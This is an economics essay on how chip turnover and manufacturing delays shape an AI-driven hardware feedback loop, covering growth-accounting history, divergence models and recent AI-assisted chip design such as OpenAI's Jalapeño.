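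The economist Edward Wolff compared seven large economies between 1880 and 1979. Countries that invested faster also had faster technical progress, even after he allowed for the ordinary effect of having more equipment. Solow found some encouragement here for the idea that investment brings new technology into use. But he noted that good opportunities to use new technology could also have attracted the investment, or that something else, such as favourable conditions for entrepreneurs, could have caused both.

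Denison's argument doesn't carry over to AI chips. The computing power that a dollar buys rose by 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, so a fleet that cost the same but was a year newer would have about 50% more computing power. Chips also supply all of the fleet's computing power, whereas equipment accounts for only about a sixth of income in the whole economy. And nobody can retrofit a finished chip with a better design.

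### Measuring quality by price

In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997) measured how quickly equipment improved by comparing its price with the price of consumer goods. If equipment of a given quality costs half as many consumer goods as before, the same amount of consumer goods buys twice as much equipment, so q has doubled.

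The method doesn't distinguish better machines from cheaper ones. Solow explained that the two look the same in aggregate statistics, whether a factory makes the old machine with half the labour or uses the same labour to make a machine twice as good. In either case, society benefits only by investing. "Investment-specific" progress includes both, as does the measure of computing power per dollar for AI chips.

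Ordinary price indexes can miss improvements in quality, so the estimate relies on work by the economist Robert Gordon to correct equipment prices for them. The corrected price fell by about 4% a year relative to consumer goods after the war. Greenwood and Jovanovic put this into a formula much like Phelps's, with equipment earning 17% of income, buildings 13% and labour the remaining 70%:

| Type of progress | Yearly rate | Multiplier | Contribution to yearly growth |
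|---|---|---|---|
| Better or cheaper equipment | 4% | 0.17 ÷ 0.70 | 0.97 percentage points |
| All other progress | 0.38% | 1 ÷ 0.70 | 0.54 percentage points |

On these figures, equipment accounts for 63% of growth and other progress for 35%. The 1997 paper's estimate of equipment's share was about 60% for 1950 to 1990.

Denison asked how much output would rise if equipment were newer. In their 1997 paper, Greenwood and colleagues instead asked how much growth came from better equipment. Better equipment can account for a large share of growth even if the average age of equipment never changes.

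The 60% figure is also at the high end. Charles Hulten, in *Growth Accounting When Technical Change is Embodied in Capital* (1992), attributed at most 20% of productivity growth in US manufacturing between 1949 and 1983 to embodied progress. His figure is a share of the growth left over after counting labour and capital, whereas the 1997 estimate also includes growth from the extra investment that better equipment leads to, which makes its share larger. Hercowitz, in *The "Embodiment" Controversy*, traces the dispute over such choices to an exchange between Solow and Dale Jorgenson in the 1960s, and the Bank of England's *Investment specific technological change and growth accounting* discusses the later claim that Jorgenson's method severely understates embodiment.

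Hulten also found that the best manufacturing equipment was up to 23% better than the average. The average machine therefore had at least 81% of the quality of the best, close to the 78% calculated earlier for AI chips during the boom. But at 4% improvement a year, the machines were about five years behind the best. The chips are only about ten months behind, because the 78% assumes that computing power per dollar improves by 36% a year.

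### Computers in the 1980s and 1990s

American companies spent billions of dollars on computers in the 1980s, but economists found little sign of a benefit in the productivity figures. Oliner and Sichel (1994), in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*, concluded that people had expected too much, because computers were still a very small part of the country's capital. Even rapid growth in their number and quality could add little to total output.

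A standard approximation shows why:

contribution to growth = share of income earned by computers × growth rate of the computer stock

If income from computers is 1% of national income and the stock of computers, adjusted for quality, grows by 20% a year, computers add only 0.2 percentage points to annual economic growth. If their share later rises to 2% and the stock grows by 40% a year, they add 0.8 points.

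Real business investment in computers more than quadrupled in the second half of the 1990s. In 2000 the same two economists estimated that the use of information technology and the production of computers together accounted for about two-thirds of a one-percentage-point rise in annual productivity growth. Part of that contribution came from computer makers becoming more efficient rather than from businesses using more computers.

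The slow start had more to do with how few computers there were than with old ones remaining in use. A company could replace its computers every few years and still have most of its money in buildings, vehicles and other machinery. But computing power is one of AI companies' main inputs, so new chips can have a large effect once they provide most of the computing power used for AI, even if they are a small share of the economy's equipment.

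### Electric motors in factories

In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with factory electrification. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899. Their share reached about half around 1920, and the large gains in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

Part of the delay came from slow equipment turnover, because factories already had working steam engines and water wheels that lasted a long time. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite David's finding that industries adding equipment quickly, including tobacco and fabricated metals, tended to adopt electricity first, as the stock equation would predict.

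Factories also had to reorganise. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with one large motor but kept the shafts and belts that carried power through the building. Owners gained more once each machine had its own motor, because they could arrange machines in the order of the work, switch them off separately and use lighter, single-storey buildings. But a new layout often needed a new building, so some of the reorganisation also had to wait until old buildings were replaced.

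### Turnover and learning

People can become more productive without new equipment. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite records showing that the Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, added no machines between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour grew by 2.3% a year, or almost 60% over the two decades. A study of 2,000 firms between 1973 and 1986 found a smaller effect, with learning raising a plant's productivity by 15% over its first 14 years.

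Greenwood and Jovanovic simulated how slow adoption and learning might combine. They raised the yearly improvement in equipment from 3.5% to 5%, as if information technology had just arrived. They assumed that about half of potential users would adopt it within 25 years and that each new plant would start out inefficient. Output per worker at first fell below its old path and took about 30 years to overtake it, compared with about 20 years without the learning period.

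On these assumptions, learning accounts for about a third of the delay. This split is rough because the economists chose the adoption curve instead of deriving it from turnover. The need to learn also slows adoption, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Diesel locomotives ran on the same tracks as steam locomotives, so railways had less to reorganise than factories did. Even so, diesels were introduced in 1925 and took about 25 years to make up half of the locomotives in use. Turnover alone can probably cause a long delay when equipment lasts for decades.

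Learning to use a new AI chip also takes time, but only months, as it did to tune software for Nvidia's GB300. Data centres don't have to reorganise their work for each chip generation, though some need new power and cooling systems. The decades-long delay in electrification is therefore a poor guide to how fast a new AI chip spreads.

### When progress keeps accelerating

Phelps assumed that technology improves at constant rates. If progress speeds up, the newest equipment improves faster than the average until the stock has adjusted. The table shows where AI chips would end up after each acceleration if spending grows 1.7-fold a year and owners retire 20% of the stock annually.

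| Improvement in computing power per dollar | Average quality compared with the newest chips | Time behind the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | 65% | 13 months |
| 2.2-fold a year | 48% | 11 months |
| 5-fold a year | 31% | 9 months |

After a single acceleration, the average chip eventually improves as fast as the newest one again, but its performance remains a smaller fraction of the newest chip's. In the second row, the fleet has about a quarter less computing power than it would have had if it had kept its first-row position relative to the frontier. If progress keeps accelerating, the fleet keeps growing more slowly than the technology. It is still fewer months behind the frontier than before, because each month brings more progress.

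Phelps also took the rate of progress as given. In the chip-technology loop, that rate depends on the computing power available, and a 2026 growth model includes this dependence for AI chips. Economists had already studied a similar feedback, in which companies learn to make better equipment by producing and investing more.

Boucekkine, del Río and Licandro (1999), in *The importance of the embodied question revisited*, found that embodiment can change long-run growth when learning depends on investment. Buyers expect better equipment to arrive soon and lower the value of what they buy today, so they invest less. This reduces learning and permanently slows progress.

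Groth and Wendner (2013), in *Embodied learning by investing and speed of convergence*, found that Phelps's result about faster adjustment can also fail. In their model, experience accumulates slowly, so a larger role for embodied progress doesn't bring the economy to its long-run path sooner.

Their model also has a limit beyond which steady growth is impossible. λ (lambda) is the percentage by which equipment quality rises when cumulative investment rises by 1%. The table applies their growth formula to an economy in which equipment earns a third of income. Without learning, that economy would grow by 2% a year.

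| Strength of learning (λ) | Long-run growth of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% a year |
| 1 | 4% a year |
| 1.5 | 8% a year |
| 2 or more | No steady rate |

Groth and Wendner keep λ below this limit to rule out explosive growth. In this example, all progress from learning arrives only in new equipment, so the need to build that equipment doesn't by itself guarantee that growth settles at a steady rate.

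## Does the delay stop the chip-technology loop from accelerating?

The turnover delay postpones the acceleration but doesn't prevent it, because the better new chips get, the sooner they provide more computing power than the old ones. If the pipeline delay means that every improvement takes some minimum time to reach a data centre, computing power can't become infinite by a particular date, the way it does in some economic models. It can still grow faster and faster until the technology nears its physical limits.

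### When a feedback loop speeds up

Whether the loop accelerates depends mainly on the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times a technology doubles when the cumulative research on it doubles. Cumulative research means all the work done so far, so 200 people working for one year add as much as 100 people working for two.

Suppose AI does all the research on chips, and chips that are twice as good let it do twice as much research each month. Every doubling of cumulative research takes twice as much work as the one before. If r is 1, the chips have also become twice as good in the meantime, so each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If r is 2, the chips have become four times as good, and the next doubling takes only half as long. In general, each doubling of cumulative research takes 2<sup>1 − r</sup> times as long as the last:

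| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as long |
| 1 | The same |
| 2 | Half as long |
| 5 | One-sixteenth as long |

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives human population growth as an example of such acceleration. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million in the year 0, but only about 40 years to double from 3.2 billion in 1960. More people could farm more land, and they also came up with better ways to farm it.

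For chips, they start from an estimate that r has recently been about 5, based on the computing power a dollar buys and all the resources spent on hardware research. An r of 5 means that if cumulative research grows by 7% a year, chips improve by about 40% a year. Several adjustments follow:

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Count only human thinking, assumed to be 60% of research inputs | About 3 |
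| Add the benefit of training more capable AI on the better chips | About 6 |
| Allow for improvements getting harder to find | About 4 |

They would lower the figure somewhat further, because many experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits. They put the chance that the chip-technology loop can sustain acceleration by itself at roughly 65%, compared with about 50% for the software loop. Every step in this estimate is rough, but r would have to be about a quarter of their estimate for the loop to stop accelerating.

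### A growth model with no delay in its threshold

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field of research makes the others more productive. Better chips, for example, provide more computing power for AI that works on software. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

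In the model, better chip technology improves only new computing equipment, and chips already installed stay as they are. But the condition for explosive growth doesn't include the retirement rate or any delay, so the need to install new equipment doesn't change whether growth becomes explosive. Similarly, in Phelps's model of steady growth, this need doesn't change the long-run outcome.

The paper also puts r for hardware at about 5, which implies that hardware research alone could produce explosive growth once AI does more than about 20% of it. If AI does a fifth of the work, doubling AI labour has about the same effect as a fifth of a doubling of all research. With an r of 5, that is enough to double chip quality once.

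In a simulation based on recent trends, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other fields. At 5% automation, hardware is far below its own threshold and contributes only 0.25 (5 × 5%). But Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill put r for software at about 1 and suggest, as a rule of thumb, adding the values when loops work together, which would give a total of about 1.25. The chip-technology loop would then help mainly by strengthening a software loop that is already close to the threshold.

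One objection is that the work AI can't yet do may slow down everything else. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that growth can become explosive despite such bottlenecks if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

The model has no pipeline delay, so a better design raises the computing power of new purchases as soon as researchers find it. At today's speeds, one trip around the loop takes at least three years, so at most two trips fit in six years, or about one if the loop depends on a new process node. Unless AI makes the trips much shorter, hardware will contribute less to growth within those six years than the simulation implies.

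### A loop with only a turnover delay

A small example shows what turnover does by itself. Let H be the quality of the newest chips and Q the average quality of the chips in service, with both starting at 1. The number of chips stays constant, so Q also measures the installed base. AI does all the chip research, and it runs on the installed base:

dH/dt = 0.37 × Q × H

At first, this improves the newest chips by about 45% a year, slightly less than the recent rise in computing power per dollar. The equation leaves out diminishing returns, so improvements never get harder to find in this model.

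If owners could upgrade every chip at once, Q would always equal H. The solution would be

H = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.37t)

which becomes infinite when t = 1 ÷ 0.37, or after 2.7 years. Mathematicians say that such a solution diverges. Nobody expects infinitely good chips, but the date shows how abruptly the loop speeds up.

Now suppose that owners replace a fifth of their chips each year:

dQ/dt = 0.2 × (H − Q)

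The loop still diverges, but only after about 6.3 years. The table shows its progress up to that point. The last column gives the half-gain time, using the earlier formula of 0.69 divided by the turnover rate.

| Year | Newest chips (H) | Average chip in service (Q) | Turnover rate | Half-gain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 20% | 3.5 years |
| 2 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 37% | 22 months |
| 4 | 6.8 | 2.1 | 64% | 13 months |
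| 5 | 19 | 3.8 | 100% | 8 months |
| 6 | 290 | 17 | 340% | 2½ months |

In this example, factories make the same number of chips every year. The turnover rate rises only because new chips become increasingly powerful compared with the chips already in service. By year 5, one year's production adds as much computing power as the whole installed base has. Better chip technology therefore shortens the turnover delay without any new factories.

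For most of the six years, however, the delay slows the loop a lot. After four years, the newest chips are almost seven times as good as at the start, but the average chip is only about twice as good, and the average chip limits the speed of research.

The final rise is also steeper with turnover. One year before its own divergence, the version without a delay has chips 2.7 times as good as at the start, while the version with turnover has new chips about 32 times as good, because they must make up for the old ones still in service. The average chip would show little sign of this for years.

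### Why the threshold stays the same

The example becomes more realistic if improvements get harder to find. With a returns parameter r, the research equation is

dH/dt = 0.37 × Q × H<sup>1 − 1/r</sup>

If every chip is upgraded at once, this diverges after 1 ÷ (0.37 × (1 − 1/r)) years. With turnover, it takes longer:

| r | Divergence with instant upgrades | Divergence with 20% turnover |
|---|---|---|
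| No diminishing returns | 2.7 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.4 years | 8.5 years |
| 2 | 5.4 years | About 15 years |
| 1 or less | Never | Never |

Turnover more than doubles the time in each case, but the threshold stays at r = 1. The reason is that retirement takes away only a fixed share of the stock. The growth rate of the installed base in this example is

0.2 × H ÷ Q − 0.2

The second 0.2 is the loss from retirement, which never grows. When r is above 1, H keeps getting further ahead of Q, so the gain from new chips eventually becomes much larger than the loss.

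*A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (Jones, 2026) includes a general proof of this point, produced by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. The economist Chad Jones had asked it in December 2025 for a better proof than the faulty one in a 2019 paper he co-wrote on AI and growth. The new proof concerns a loop in which new ideas raise investment in capital, and capital helps to produce new ideas. Its "loop gain" is the strength of the first effect multiplied by the strength of the second, after allowing for diminishing returns in each. Growth diverges if the loop gain is above 1. Depreciation doesn't appear in this condition because a loss proportional to the capital stock can't keep up with feedback that grows more than proportionally.

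The chip example has almost the same form, with the installed base as the capital and chip quality as the ideas. Doubling H doubles new production, so the first effect has a strength of 1. The second has a strength of r. Multiplying them gives a loop gain of r, so the threshold is the same with or without turnover.

The average chip in service is a weighted average of all past vintages, and the weight of each vintage fades as its chips retire. Ichida (2026), in *Memory-induced blow-up solutions and their dynamical transitions in distributed delay differential equations*, analysed growth that depends on a fading average of the past in this way. If growth rises more than proportionally with that average, the solution diverges whether the past fades quickly or slowly. Ichida's follow-up, *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations* (2026), gives conditions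 for divergence in a wider family of equations, which includes the chip loop above.

### A loop with a fixed delay

In the turnover example, the first chips of a new design start work as soon as researchers finish the design. There are only a few of them, but if they are good enough, they can do more than all the old chips combined. Real chips spend months in factories first, and during that time the new design adds no computing power.

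Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines how such a wait affects a feedback loop. The important quantity is the generation time, which is how long one full trip around the loop takes. If it can never fall below six months, the loop can complete at most 20 trips in ten years. Each trip brings a finite improvement, so the total improvement after 20 trips is also finite. The same is true for any other finite period and any other minimum above zero.

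A loop can therefore diverge only if its generation time shrinks fast enough for infinitely many trips around the loop to fit into a finite period. Trips of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/4 year and so on all fit into two years, but trips of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on add up to an unlimited time, so a loop with those trip times doesn't diverge. The improvements must also add up without limit, though each one doesn't have to be larger than the last. Larger improvements can't make up for a generation time that shrinks too slowly.

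Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. In the model, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because the researchers then run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. But if making the new chips takes at least six months, no doubling can take less time than that. Computers would be eight times as fast after three and a half years and would then become four times as fast every year, which is extremely rapid but ordinary exponential growth.

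### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

A fixed generation time doesn't always lead to exponential growth. If each trip multiplies the technology by more than the last, growth keeps accelerating even though the trips never get shorter. Take a technology A that follows

dA/dt = A²

and starts at 1. Without a delay, the solution is A = 1 ÷ (1 − t), which diverges after one year. Now let the growth rate depend on the level of A one year earlier, and suppose that A was constant at 1 until the loop began.

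During the first year, A grows by 1² = 1 and reaches 2. During the second year, growth depends on the first year's values, which rose from 1 to 2. The average of their squares is 7/3, so A grows by 7/3 and reaches about 4.3. Repeating the calculation gives the values below.

| Year | A with a one-year delay | Growth during the year | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 times | 12 months |
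| 2 | 4.3 | 2.2 times | 11 months |
| 3 | 13.3 | 3.1 times | 7 months |
| 4 | 78 | 5.9 times | 5 months |

The doubling time falls each year, although every trip around the loop still takes exactly one year. For this reason, Ord warns against confusing doubling time with generation time. Even if the doubling time kept shrinking towards zero, A would still be finite on every date.

The usual economic equations have trouble representing this kind of growth because they make progress proportional to some power of the current technology. Growth is exponential if the power is exactly 1 and diverges if it is any higher, with nothing in between. Ord argues that once a model includes realistic generation times, growth that accelerates without diverging becomes the normal case.

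Rising growth rates are therefore poor evidence that a loop will diverge. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow faster than exponentially but never become infinite. A measured value of r is similarly weak evidence, because it describes only the progress researchers have observed so far.

### Both delays in the chip loop

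The pipeline delay is part of the generation time, so Ord's argument applies to the chip-technology loop. The table adds the delay to the earlier example, which had 20% turnover and no diminishing returns. In this version, new chips use the best design from either one or three years earlier. One year is roughly today's wait for a new design on an existing process, while three years is closer to the full delay when some of the design work is included. All figures show the quality of the newest design, which starts at 1.

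| Year | Instant upgrades | Turnover only | Turnover and a 1-year wait | Turnover and a 3-year wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 4 | Diverged after 2.7 years | 6.8 | 5.1 | 4.4 |
| 6 | – | 290 | 22 | 11 |
| 8 | – | Diverged after 6.3 years | 1,500 | 43 |

Neither version with a wait ever diverges, but the one-year version is still accelerating when it passes the turnover-only version's year-6 level, only about a year and a half after that version reached it. The length of each trip around the loop matters much more here than whether the loop can diverge in theory. By year 8, the newest design is about 35 times worse with a three-year wait than with a one-year wait.

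The fixed wait has little effect at first, because AI is still running on the original chips with or without it. It matters more once research depends on the results of earlier trips around the loop. Turnover, by contrast, slows the loop most at the beginning, and its effect shrinks as chips improve. In these equations, better chips do not shorten the wait, which would require faster manufacturing, testing and installation.

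Ord doubts that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. Some AI feedback loops, such as improving the tools around a model, take only seconds, but they change only a small part of the system and would probably run out of improvements quickly. Developing a better pretraining method takes months, and designing a successor to EUV lithography, which prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. Even if AI does all the thinking, a wafer still has to pass through dozens of layers of physical processing.

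As AI takes over more research, generation times might fall from human speeds towards this minimum, and growth would speed up while they fell. If each later trip around the loop multiplied chip quality by the same factor, growth would then settle at a much faster exponential rate.

### Where physical limits come in

Chips can't improve forever, so even a loop with no delay would eventually stop. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect r to fall below 1 as a technology approaches its limits, which would turn accelerating growth into an S-shaped curve. Ord adds that progress might stall well before the ultimate limits of physics. For example, the best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than the best possible computer of any kind.

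A limit makes the difference between infinite and merely accelerating growth less important. If the example loop ran unhindered up to *GATE*'s limit of a 100,000-fold improvement, it would get there at the following times:

| Version of the loop | Time to become 100,000 times as good |
|---|---|
| Instant upgrades | 2.7 years |
| Turnover only | 6.3 years |
| Turnover and a 1-year wait | About 8½ years |
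| Turnover and a 3-year wait | About 11½ years |

All four versions reach the limit, although only two would have diverged without it. The one-year wait adds more than two years in total because it recurs on every pass through the loop. Real chips would take longer to reach the limit than any of these figures, since improvements would get harder to find well before that point.

Growth also doesn't have to accelerate for long to have large effects. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast and then sped it up no further, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old pace.

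## Could AI shorten the delay?

AI already shortens chip design, but a new chip spends about a year in manufacturing, testing and installation after its designers finish. If AI cut design time by 90%, a chip that now takes two and a half to three years from first plans to data centre would still take about 14 months. The turnover delay depends on how many chips factories make and who buys them. One large AI developer could renew most of its fleet within weeks by buying half of the first new chips, though other buyers would wait longer.

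### What AI has automated so far

In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system, later named AlphaChip, could position a chip's large blocks in under six hours, a job that took engineers months. Google then used it for several generations of its TPU. Other researchers, including a group at the University of California, San Diego, found that older methods did as well or better in their tests. Google replied that these researchers had skipped the system's training on earlier chips and given it too little computing power. The dispute was about one step of chip layout, and newer AI systems do much more.

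Nvidia's researchers have built AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, for chip design. One writes the code that checks a layout against a factory's rules. Nvidia reports that for a node below 3 nanometres, the agent needed about four minutes per rule instead of weeks, and its code made no errors in the test. At that rate, it could write the checks for 1,000 rules in under three days. Another agent laid out small 2-nanometre circuits in up to 19.4% less area than an earlier AI method.

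Two young companies have automated nearly all the steps from a written description to a finished chip design. James reports in *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec* that an agent from Verkor produced the layout of a small processor in 12 hours. Nobody has made the chip. According to TechSpot's *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* (2026), Verkor used an academic model of a 7-nanometre process, so a manufacturer would need a new layout for its own process.

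Architect Labs announced a larger design, an AI chip called Redwood, in August 2026. Two people wrote the specification, and the company's AI system designed and verified the chip in under two weeks. The Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that the system can redo and retest the design within 48 hours of a change, but that checking the whole chip takes longer because it relies on conventional design software. Redwood works on an FPGA, which shows that its logic is sound. Only a manufactured chip would show how fast the circuits run, how hot they get and how many of them work.

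### OpenAI's nine-month chip

Jalapeño, OpenAI's first chip, is better evidence because it has been physically made. OpenAI designed it with Broadcom to run finished AI models rather than train new ones. In June OpenAI (2026) announced that the companies had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months. It credited close work between its hardware and software teams, Broadcom's experience and the use of OpenAI's own AI models.

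The time saved depends on when the count starts. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* says an advanced chip usually takes 18 to 24 months to develop, and often longer. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team, to tape-out.

| Start of the count | Time to tape-out | Saving compared with 18 to 24 months |
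|---|---|---|
| Initial design | 9 months | 50% to 63% |
| First hiring | About 16 months | 11% to 33% |

The nine-month figure is probably closer to a like-for-like comparison, since an established chip company doesn't have to hire a team for each project. But the new team may have settled some of the architecture before the official start. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) also puts the saving at about half.

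AI accounted for only part of that saving. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that engineers first optimised components themselves and then gave them to the models (*Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip*, 2026). The models searched for better settings, which made the circuits smaller and took weeks off the schedule, far less than the nine to 15 months by which the project beat the usual time.

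Brockman was describing only one use of AI, and others may have saved more time. In August OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reported that AI had shortened the cycles of design, measurement and verification, but gave no figure for the time saved. Shan and colleagues also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team. Nobody has designed the same chip both with and without AI, so it is hard to measure how much each factor contributed.

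In late August, OpenAI was still qualifying Jalapeño for production and planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year. If tape-out came in the autumn of 2025, about 16 months after mid-2024, manufacturing and testing will have taken more than a year by the time the chip reaches a data centre, compared with nine months for design.

OpenAI has since used its models to help design another company's chips, and described this work with AMD in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, reports that the models improved AMD's next flagship GPU by 14% on a combined measure of power use, performance and area. The collaboration did a year's worth of development in less than five months. AMD has not yet released the GPU, so the gain hasn't reached any data centre.

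### If design took a tenth of the time

The table uses TechTime's range for design time and the earlier estimate of a year from tape-out to the first chips in service. It assumes AI cuts design time by 90% and changes nothing else.

| Stage | Today | With 90% less design time |
|---|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 18 to 24 months | About 2 months |
| First samples | 6 months | 6 months |
| Production, packaging and installation | 6 months | 6 months |
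| Total | 30 to 36 months | About 14 months |

Making design ten times as fast makes the whole process only a little over twice as fast. Cutting the remaining two months of design by another 90% would save less than two months more. To go much faster, a company would have to shorten the steps after tape-out.

The pipeline delay starts when the design is finished, so faster design shortens each trip around the chip-technology loop but leaves the pipeline delay at a year. Better verification can shorten the pipeline delay, because fixing an error in the lowest layers of a chip can take up to six months of new wafer processing. If AI finds the error before tape-out, the company avoids that wait. But designers who hurry and miss it can lose more time to reprocessing than they saved on design. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* says AI-assisted work must still go through strict verification.

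Faster design helps most when the chip can use an existing node. Davidson and colleagues expect companies in a hurry to favour designs that don't require them to refit factories. AMD's 14% gain is similar to the 10% to 15% speed increase TSMC expects from its A14 node, though the two measures differ. A14 takes five to seven years to develop and bring to high volume, while a better layout can go into the next chip made on an existing node. Designers can't repeat that gain indefinitely, because each round leaves less wasted area and power to remove.

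### Moving wafers through the factory sooner

A wafer on an advanced node goes through hundreds of steps, and most have to happen in a fixed order because each layer is built on top of the last. But wafers also spend much of their time waiting for machines, and factories can move urgent batches to the front of each queue. If a batch spent half of its 20 weeks in the factory waiting, moving it to the front could save up to ten weeks.

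Priority works only for a small share of wafers, because each urgent batch delays the others. It can speed up samples and corrections, which need few wafers, but does little for a production run that fills the factory. In the worked example, saving ten weeks on the samples would cut the total from about 14 months to about 12.

A factory could shorten everyone's wait by keeping its machines less busy. In the simplest model of a queue, with a single machine and random arrivals, the average wait is

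wait = processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is busy. A machine that is busy 90% of the time causes an average wait of nine times the processing time. At 80%, the wait falls to four times. Real factories have many interchangeable machines and plan their work, so their waits are much shorter, but they still rise steeply as a factory fills up.

Going from 90% to 80% also cuts output by about a ninth. The manufacturer would finish its first chips sooner but make fewer chips overall, which shortens the pipeline delay but lengthens the turnover delay. Better scheduling by AI could reduce the waiting without this loss, as could extra machines if the manufacturer can get them.

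### Learning from fewer wafers

AI could help engineers raise the yield of a new process by tracing defects to their causes and choosing more informative experiments. Suppose a process needs six rounds of improvement, each lasting 16 weeks and depending on the one before. That takes almost two years. If AI helped engineers learn as much in three rounds, it would save about 11 months, but each round would still take 16 weeks.

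Simulation could replace some rounds where the physics is well understood. It is less reliable for a new material or machine, because engineers need measurements from real wafers to know whether the simulation is right.

Faster yield learning can shorten both delays. A large chip can enter production sooner on a new node, and the factory then gets more working chips from the same number of wafers. The gain is much smaller on a mature process with a high yield.

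AI may also take longer to automate this work than chip design. Davidson and colleagues point out that experienced researchers pass much of the chip industry's knowledge to their apprentices, so AI developers have little written material to train models on. Experiments on physical equipment also give slower feedback than software tests.

### Building factories faster

TSMC needs 2–3 years to build a factory and another 1–2 years to ramp up its output. If robots and better planning halved the construction time, the total would fall from 3–5 years to 2–3.5 years. This would mainly shorten the turnover delay, since a new factory mainly adds output. It would shorten the pipeline delay only for a process that existing factories couldn't run.

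Construction can go much faster when money is plentiful, as it did for xAI's Colossus data centre. A chip factory is harder to build quickly because it needs very clean air, pure chemicals and machines that companies such as ASML make in limited numbers.

Robots would therefore have to speed up work at the equipment makers and their suppliers as well as at the building site. If ASML had to expand its own factories before it could double its output, chipmakers would have to wait for that expansion.

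### How short could the physical steps become?

Optimists expect AI to save a lot of time throughout the process. Chen (2026), an architect at the AI chip company Tenstorrent, argues in *Semiconductor Development Cycles Will Shrink Faster Than Expected* that development could take a third as long as it does now, with many chips finished in six to nine months. Chen says that design problems that once took weeks or even three months to fix now often take days, and that the turnaround time for test chips is starting to fall from months towards days.

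Companies also have a strong incentive to save time. Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in its latest reported quarter, or about $36 billion a month. One month's revenue is more than half of what TSMC plans to invest in all of 2026. If a better chip could earn even a small part of that revenue a few months sooner, its maker could afford idle machines, duplicate experiments and wafers that it might have to scrap.

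The shortest current figures are 12 weeks for wafer processing, six weeks for testing and packaging, and 19 days from the arrival of xAI's first rack to the start of training. Together they add up to about five months. If half of the manufacturing time is waiting and a company could remove all of it, about three months would remain. With two months for design, a new chip could then reach a data centre in about five months instead of 14, provided that verification is good enough to start production without testing samples first.

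Sceptics can answer that this calculation assumes that almost nothing goes wrong. The newest nodes probably take longer than 12 weeks, and one missed error would use up most of the time saved. A standard reliability test also runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and testing thousands of chips at once doesn't shorten it. Raising the temperature further saves time, but it can cause failures that would never happen in normal use.

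Many manufacturing steps have similar limits. Depositing or etching material takes time, and doing either faster can make the layer less even. More machines let a factory process more wafers at once, but each wafer still has to go through the steps in order. Chen gives no data for the claim about test chips, and a complete chip can't be made in days on an advanced process that takes 12 to 20 weeks.

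How much time AI could save in the factory depends largely on how much of the 12 to 20 weeks is waiting rather than processing. Money and better planning can remove waiting. Processing time falls only if engineers develop faster machines or a process with fewer steps, and both need years of physical testing at today's pace. Chen expects production limits to become visible much sooner as design speeds up.

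### Making more chips

The turnover delay shortens when factories produce more chips relative to the number already installed. Davidson and colleagues note that AI-designed process improvements could raise output from existing factories as well as improve each chip. This is quicker than building new factories, but TSMC has so far mentioned gains of only 1% or 2% from AI in its factories.

Larger increases in production shorten the delay most when production has stopped growing. If production is flat and 20% of installed chips are retired each year, half the benefit of a better chip takes three and a half years to arrive. If factories doubled their output on the day the better chip went on sale, the wait would fall to about two years. The reduction is smaller during a boom. Raising the growth of the stock from 2.6-fold to fourfold a year would cut the wait only from seven months to five.

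### Replacing old chips early

Early replacement raises computing power only where old chips take up electricity or space that new ones need. If a new chip does k times as much work per watt, an owner at a full site keeps this share of its output as a net gain:

net gain ÷ output of the new chip = 1 − 1/k

When a Blackwell replaces an H100, k is about 1.76, so the owner keeps 43%. The loss of the old chips matters less when the improvement is larger. According to Shan and colleagues, Nvidia's Rubin system does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200, an earlier Blackwell system, so an owner making that replacement would keep about 81%.

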